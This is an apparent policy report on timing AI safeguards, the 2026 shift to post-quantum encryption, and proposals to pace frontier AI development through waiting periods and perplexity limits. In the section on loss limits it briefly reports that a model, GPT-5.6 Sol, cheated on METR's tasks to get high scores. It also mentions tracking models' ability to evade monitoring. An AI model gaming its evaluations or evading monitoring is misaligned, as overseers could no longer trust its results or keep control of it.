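The two sides are equal when p = E / (E + L). Expected cost is therefore lowest if the safeguard is ready by the date when the probability of arrival reaches that value. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, because a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing demand faces the same choice.

In this invented example, a forecast gives a capability a 10% chance of arriving by month 12, 25% by month 20 and 50% by month 36. The safeguard takes nine months to build. The last two columns halve the forecast dates, as if progress were twice as fast.

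| Cost of a late month | Plan for a probability of | Ready by | Start by | Ready by, at double speed | Start by, at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an early month | 50% | Month 36 | Month 27 | Month 18 | Month 9 |
| 3 times an early month | 25% | Month 20 | Month 11 | Month 10 | Month 1 |
| 9 times an early month | 10% | Month 12 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Three months ago |

A company that plans around the median forecast is thus treating finishing a month late as no worse than finishing a month early. If each month early costs $1 million and each month late costs $9 million, finishing at month 36 instead of month 12 raises the expected cost by about $50 million (assuming the probability rises evenly between the forecast dates). If a month costs $1 million either way, finishing at month 12 instead of month 36 raises the expected cost by only about $9 million. In this example,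 a company unsure how much lateness would cost loses less by overestimating that cost than by underestimating it.

The company also has to allow for progress being faster than forecast. If it plans to be ready by month 12 and progress turns out twice as fast, the chance that the capability arrives before then rises from 10% to 31%. If the company thinks there is a 30% chance of such a doubling, the date by which the capability has a 10% chance of arriving moves from month 12 to about month 8. A company that needs nine months to prepare would miss that date even if it started immediately.

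### Weaknesses of the calculation

Companies rarely know L, but they can sometimes estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts to imagine that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In that scenario, their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of made-to-order DNA to screen their customers and orders.

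The difference of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 expected deaths a year, or about 70 a month. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so each month without these measures would cost over $700 million. Even if having them early cost $50 million a month (an invented figure), they should be ready by the date when the capability has about a 7% chance of having arrived. This calculation is weak because it relies on the experts' two risk estimates, which nobody can check against experience because such epidemics are so rare.

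The harm from preparing late also seldom rises steadily. An attacker may need months to exploit a new capability, so the first month of exposure might do little harm, or a single attack in the first week might do nearly all of it. If being late causes a fixed loss of $100 million, however long the delay, and each month of preparing early costs $1 million, waiting another month lowers the expected cost only while the chance of arrival in the next month is below 1%. In the invented forecast, that chance first passes 1% at month 12.

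The calculation depends most on the early part of a forecast, which is usually the least reliable. For example, the AI Futures Project inferred a speed-up in November that it had given less than a 4% chance in August. A forecaster's record is little help in judging such small probabilities. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated events a 10% chance, it would be unsurprising for anywhere from zero to four of them to happen.

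A safeguard adopted early may also turn out to be flawed. Cryptographers designed HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens it. No working system depended on HAWK yet, but a company that had adopted it early would have had to pay for a second replacement. This risk favors starting with work that is useful against several threats, especially since AI researchers have been poor at predicting the order in which capabilities arrive.

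### Dates and triggers

A company can start preparing on a fixed date or wait for a trigger, such as a model passing a test. Waiting for a trigger keeps spending low if the capability never comes, and it doesn't require an accurate forecast.

Waiting for a trigger fails when preparation takes longer than the warning the trigger gives. The first clear signs of the 2026 jumps in hacking ability came two to six months before them. A company that waited for those signs before starting a safeguard that takes nine months to prepare would have finished three to seven months late. A company can restrict access to its own model within days, so that step could safely wait for a trigger. A larger safety buffer gives more warning, but faster progress uses it up sooner.

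Many preparations have a slow part that needs a set date and a quick part that can wait for a trigger. For example, a company might spend seven months building and testing a system that checks the identity of customers who want help with hacking, then leave it switched off. If switching it on takes two months, even the shortest warning of 2026 would have been just long enough.

People also have to agree that the trigger has occurred. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) draws on experience of replacing encryption systems to argue that by the time everyone agrees an attack is practical, organizations will wish they had started years earlier.

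### The move to new encryption in 2026

Encryption is a good test of this argument because replacing it takes years. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and lets a browser check that a website is genuine. It relies on mathematical problems thought to be too hard for an attacker to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US standards agency, NIST, has published replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, based on other problems.

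A threat from AI brought the work forward in December. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, but said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards.

An executive order in June had already moved the deadline for federal agencies to finish adopting quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030, and Google had chosen 2029 for its own systems, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). On 27 October, NIST published its general timetable, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Under it, NIST would disallow the vulnerable methods after 2035, as *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography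 After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that 37 days later, NIST announced it would soon publish a faster timetable.

| Who has to move | Earlier date | Date by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 2035 | 2030 |
| Everyone else who follows NIST's standards | After 2035 | Earlier, but not yet announced |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | "Several years out" | First half of 2027 |

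Bringing a deadline forward doesn't shorten the work. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged those responsible for the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. But the first of its six steps is to list where they use cryptography, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that operators also have to find and remove several unapproved methods, some of them widely used to secure websites.

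Some equipment can't be updated. Hurst notes that a device bought today may still be running in 20 years, and that changing how it checks its own software may mean replacing a circuit board. The NSA has warned that some new purchases may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must therefore use quantum-resistant methods. Following a rule like this at the time of purchase costs far less than applying it afterwards.

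An earlier upgrade shows that such work can overrun badly. The US government told its agencies to add DNSSEC, which protects domain name records against forgery, by December 2009. The agencies had guidance, a trial system, and a deadline for submitting their plans. Nearly 17 years later, Hurst reports, NIST can still find federal web domains without DNSSEC.

Secret data needs stronger encryption before anyone can break the current kind, because adversaries are already recording encrypted messages to decrypt later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a test for when to start. If data must stay secret for x years and switching to new encryption takes y years, the owner is too late when x + y is greater than the number of years until an attack is possible. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, the switch takes four, and an attack becomes possible in 12. The hospital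 should have started two years ago. Digital signatures only need to be replaced by the time an attack is possible, because nobody can use a forged signature before then.

Outsiders can't calculate how much warning the AI discoveries gave, because Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping the exact dates secret. But the companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that other laboratories could find them too. A rival six months behind might do so by mid-2027. That is about when the two companies expect to finish their own change, and more than three years before federal agencies must finish theirs. The rival might instead fail to find the weaknesses, or find only attacks that are too expensive to carry out.

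The discoveries probably came too late to serve as a trigger for many large organizations to start preparing. Those organizations are still much better off than they might have been, because mathematicians and standards bodies had spent years preparing for quantum computers and the replacement methods were ready when a different threat appeared. Most of that preparation was useful even though planners had guessed the wrong cause, or at least not the one that came first.

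The new methods may have weaknesses of their own. In late November Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind two of NIST's standards and said it had become "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) examined the results and remains confident in its standards, and Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers saw no threat to encryption in use. An organization can limit the risk by designing its systems so that it can replace any method quickly, which engineers call crypto-agility. The design work is slow, but the organization has to do it only once, whichever method fails next.

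### Preparations that pay at any speed

Some safeguards, such as fixing known software flaws and practicing recovery from an attack, are useful whether or not a stronger model appears. If their everyday benefits cover their cost, E is zero or less, and the best time to prepare is now, whatever the forecast. Resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, consists largely of such safeguards.

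In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central. They regard AI as transformative, but expect its effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast models improve. On this view, a sudden gain in test scores leaves more time to adapt than it seems, because hospitals, courts and factories will take years to reorganize around the new models.

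AI's rapid gains have not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, so a planner worried about mass unemployment might reasonably give more weight to how fast companies adopt AI than to the latest benchmark results.

Some harms, however, don't require wide adoption. A single criminal group with a capable model can attack thousands of organizations that have never used AI, and a single laboratory that can break a common form of encryption can read messages from people who know nothing about the discovery. The epidemic in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would need only a few people able to make a virus. For such harms, the relevant delay is the time the attacker needs, which may be weeks.

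Slow organizational change makes this problem worse because it also delays defenses. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI model may take just as long to replace its encryption. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore a reason to expect a slower effect on jobs and to start defensive work earlier. Early work fits their emphasis on resilience, since a hospital that recovers quickly can survive some attacks it didn't foresee.

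Organizations can easily claim to be resilient, but it is hard to verify that they are. In June a group of intelligence agencies told company boards that having controls "is not enough", because leaders must be confident that the controls will work in a real incident, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. A hospital can test its resilience by switching off its computers for a day and checking whether staff can still give patients the right drugs. The drill takes some working time, but its usefulness doesn't depend on any view about AI.

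Resilience also has limits. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't make stolen medical records secret again, and a hospital with spare beds may still be overwhelmed by an epidemic. Irreversible harms have to be prevented, so planners still need to set a date by which safeguards against them must be in place.

### The cost of false alarms

Planners who weigh the harm of being late against the harm of being early will usually prepare sooner than they needed to. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the safeguard should be ready by the date at which the forecast gives a 10% chance that the capability has arrived. Nine times out of ten, the capability will arrive after that date. Critics will see the precautions as unnecessary, even if every forecast was sound.

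Preparations can be worth making even when most warnings are false alarms. Suppose a shopkeeper by a river can respond to each flood warning by spending $1,000 to move stock upstairs, which prevents $10,000 of damage if a flood follows. If one warning in five is followed by a flood, the shopkeeper spends an average of $5,000 to prevent each $10,000 of damage. These savings are lost if the false alarms lead the shopkeeper to ignore later warnings.

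Evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's actual false-alarm rate and whether people took shelter. The first study measured deaths directly, but areas with more false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect deaths.

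Too many alarms can also exhaust the experts who respond to them. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital program for detecting sepsis that overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A company that sets its triggers very low could overwhelm its safety staff in the same way.

AI has already had a well-known false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce convincing false news. It released the model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month wait was a modest inconvenience for researchers, but some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and later warnings from AI companies have met the same suspicion.

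Vague warnings are also a problem because they can't be scored, and repeating them every few months will make them sound like false alarms even if the danger is real. In August more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The intelligence agencies had also said "months" in June. A warning of a 20% chance within a year would be easier to defend if nothing happened.

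The encryption warning on 2 December had a similar weakness. The three American agencies responsible, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" but asked industry to upgrade quickly. They did not identify the methods at risk. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that the two main kinds of web encryption were affected, while a former NSA official called the change a strategic priority, not an emergency. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

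Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems out of service. E should include these harms of acting early. The agencies had a reason to be vague, since naming the weak methods would also show attackers where to look. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reduced the problem by urging organizations with critical systems or sensitive data to speed up, while recommending a measured approach for most others, who would lose less by being late.

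False alarms do the most harm when they lead to steps nobody can undo. In February 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed an American soldier, and the government decided to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine from October to December. No epidemic came, and the government stopped the vaccinations after some recipients developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later estimates put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

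Some advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. That would have separated the slow step, production, from the harmful one, vaccination, but the virus might have spread faster than doctors could vaccinate people. AI companies can more easily prepare a restriction early and delay imposing it, because once it is tested they can switch it on for every customer within hours.

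## Can development be slowed when preparations fall behind?

A company that can't finish a safeguard in time can sometimes delay the capability it guards against. In the opening example, the safeguard takes nine months and the capability arrives after six. If the company slowed its progress by a third, those six months of progress would take nine, and the safeguard would be ready. Company leaders call this pacing. Individual companies have done it for weeks at a time, but as of early December 2026 no law or agreement can make the whole industry slow down.

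### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one of them. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

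By September, Amodei thought that point had come. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

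Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further that month with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason objects that existing models already have some of those traits. In November, Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that can then build even better AI.

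In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Going to court is a slow way to respond to a sudden capability gain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only 28 days after its first suspicions about the model.

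OpenAI made its own proposal in two essays in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits on how strong their models may become. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, then wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the purpose is to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

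*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, set a speed limit on self-improvement, and give the government power to hold back risky training. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

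| Proposal | What would trigger it | What would follow | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Not specified | Use of tools that don't exist yet | Governments |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits | A ban | Federal government, with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government blocks the model | A court |
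| OpenAI's limits, November | A model reaches an agreed limit | The company goes no further until its safeguards are adequate | Each company |
| Amodei's outline, November | The end of training, for the waiting period | No use in building the next model for 60 to 90 days | Government |

Amodei's waiting period has the simplest trigger, the end of training, so nobody has to forecast when a capability will arrive or agree on a test for it.

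### How much would a waiting period slow progress?

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days. Its researchers work at twice their unaided speed with the current model and would work at 2.5 times their unaided speed with the new one, but they have to keep using the current model during the waiting period. The company loses 3% of the research it would have done in those 90 days if the wait is 14 days, 13% if it is 60 days and 20% if it is 90 days.

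A company loses more research by waiting to use a new model when the jump in capability is larger. If the model would let researchers work at four times their unaided speed, the company would lose 8% of the research by waiting 14 days and half by waiting 90. A waiting period therefore slows a company most when AI is speeding up research most, and few provisions in company safety frameworks do this.

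Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version "as an experiment". Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve its successor and gives researchers time to study the model first. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, agrees that the wait would limit the recursive part of recursive self-improvement.

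The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too little. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the most dangerous level. Waiting 14 days each time would add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days each time would add 12 to 18 months. Only the longer delay would leave time to build most of the safeguards this report has discussed.

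### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's limits require a measure of how strong a model is, and Pachocki suggests perplexity, the measure of text prediction behind OpenAI's loss figures. For example, a weak model might give the correct pieces of a four-piece text probabilities of 50%, 12.5%, 50% and 12.5%. Multiplied together, these make 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. A stronger model that gives each piece 50% has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so if companies agreed not to go below 3, they could build the first model but not the second.

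Real differences between models are much smaller. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss of OpenAI's models, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when the models began to solve open mathematics problems. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 47%.

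Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that using loss as a limit has three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists his examples with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The last column adds an invented limit of 0.89.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | With a limit of 0.89 |
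|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through two more capable models. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company can shift the number by changing how it arranges its training or formats the test. It might, for example, save most of its programming data for a stage after the measurement. OpenAI's loss has recently been falling by 0.156 a year, so making it look just 0.02 higher would gain the company about seven weeks. At the pace before February, the same change would have gained it nearly 11 months.

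His last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for high scores can get them by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that capability among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity rose about half as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If leading companies are similar, which Ivanov doubts can be assumed, a cap that stopped them from improving pretraining would at most halve the speed of progress. The best models would then gain about 7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of 14, and a ten-point safety buffer would last 16 months instead of fewer than nine. Companies would probably respond to the cap by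 putting more effort into everything else, so the real slowdown would be smaller.

Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss alone are strong, but Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". The two companies therefore disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits in many possible schemes. A METR colleague thought it much better than training compute, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

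### Would any measure have caught the jumps of 2026?

A limit on loss might have made OpenAI check its safeguards in time for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose that in early February OpenAI had promised to stop and check them once its loss fell another 0.03. That would have taken 16 months at the old pace, but it took a little over two at the pace METR's researchers estimate for the months that followed. OpenAI would have had to stop in April, more than three months before its tests showed what Astra could do. It would not have needed to recognize the new trend, which was invisible at the time. But the 0.03 is arbitrary. Nobody knew which abilities would arrive at which loss, and a slightly lower limit would have been reached too late.

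| Measure | Before Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Before GPT-6 Astra (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Unknown outside Anthropic | About three months' notice, with a limit set in advance |
| Broad capability indexes | None; Anthropic's index jumped with the model itself | None; the main indexes stayed on trend |
| Training compute | Doubtful; most Claude models of 2026 used less than California's threshold | Unknown |
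| Steps completed in simulated attacks | About two months | About four months |
| Speed of AI research | None; METR's estimate came in November | None |

Counting steps in simulated attacks gave the most dependable notice, but only about hacking, so it would have missed a jump in biology. Loss is the only measure in the table that might give early notice of a jump in an ability nobody had thought to test for, though it can't identify the ability. A company could combine the two by treating a fall in loss as the signal to run every dangerous-capability test at once.

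The speed of research is the measure closest to the purpose of pacing, but it has taken the longest to produce an answer. In its share filing at the start of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had apparently crossed the threshold already. A threshold is a poor trigger for urgent action if well-informed people can't agree whether it has been crossed.

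### Who would gain from a slower race?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. The charge is partly fair for compulsory tests and audits, which cost a startup a larger share of its budget than they do Anthropic, but much weaker for the waiting period, which applies only to a much stronger model and so restrains the leading developer.

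In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also distrusts Amodei on this question, but from the opposite direction. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, which is an argument for a law written by people outside the industry. The objection applies to OpenAI's self-enforced limits at least as much as to Amodei's outline.

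Competition with China is the objection Amodei takes most seriously, since he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. How strong the objection is depends on how much American companies would slow down. If they are six months ahead and Chinese companies keep their present speed, slowing by 3%, as in the 14-day example, would preserve the American lead for nearly 17 years. Slowing by 20% would preserve it for two and a half years, and slowing by half for one year. The lead might last longer, because followers learn from the leader's models and so might slow down too. Modest pacing therefore doesn't need China's agreement, but a cap that halved the speed of progress would soon need it. The two governments have so far set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

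The same problem exists between American companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. The usual solution is an enforceable agreement, but antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

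On 18 September, within days of Amodei's first essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

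The lawsuit may explain some of the careful wording used since. Kaplan, restating OpenAI's proposal, says companies would adopt common limits "individually". A company that slows down alone has not made an agreement, but if several companies announced the same limit in the same month, the plaintiffs could argue that this looks much like one. A law would remove this problem because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring.

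### Could outsiders check?

Under OpenAI's proposal, each company would measure loss on its own private code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that the two companies' published curves can therefore be compared in shape but not in height. A common loss limit of 0.75 would mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Rupture Brief adds that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier.

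Part of this problem has a known technical fix. An independent body could keep one secret text, run every company's pretrained models on it, and average the loss per character instead of per token, since companies divide text into tokens differently. This would make the figures comparable and the test harder to game, but it would not reveal what a company does in reinforcement learning.

Checking a waiting period requires a different kind of access. An evaluator has to know when training ended, what the staff used the model for in the following weeks, and whether anyone used an unfinished version before that. Only someone inside the company could find this out, which is a practical reason for Amodei's embedded evaluators. An international version is far off because neither the United States nor China would readily let the other's inspectors read its companies' records.

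### What would a delay cost?

Amodei makes the case against delay more vividly than most of his opponents do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people will die because of every month of delay. Rao (2026) replies in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that slower development would go more smoothly and therefore make faster progress overall. That would be true if haste led to an accident that stopped AI development for a year, but nobody can show that it would.

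A six-week delay in training would do patients little harm. They would wait longer for a treatment only if it were held back by the limits of the newest model, and hospitals and drug trials usually take years to make use of new methods. Today's models would also remain available. An indefinite ban would do much more harm, and Sanders and Casar would have to argue that the danger from AI outweighs it.

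### What is in force in December 2026

The widest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Trump and six companies signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They did not agree to slow development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

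Everything else is, in practice, a company's own decision. OpenAI, which had already paused some training in August, paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief's account of Altman and Brockman's essay. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their loss curves. Anthropic has also let METR's evaluators in, adopted the 14-day wait, held back the general release of new frontier models, and put off pretraining its next model from November to January. It says it used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that figure means little unless we know how serious the issues were. Investors did not obviously mind the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced it.

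No company has accepted a common limit, and Congress has not passed any of the bills. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 7 December, Pachocki was still arguing for a common limit, saying "We must establish a stopping point." The closest thing to a test of pacing will come in January, when Anthropic must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if they aren't.
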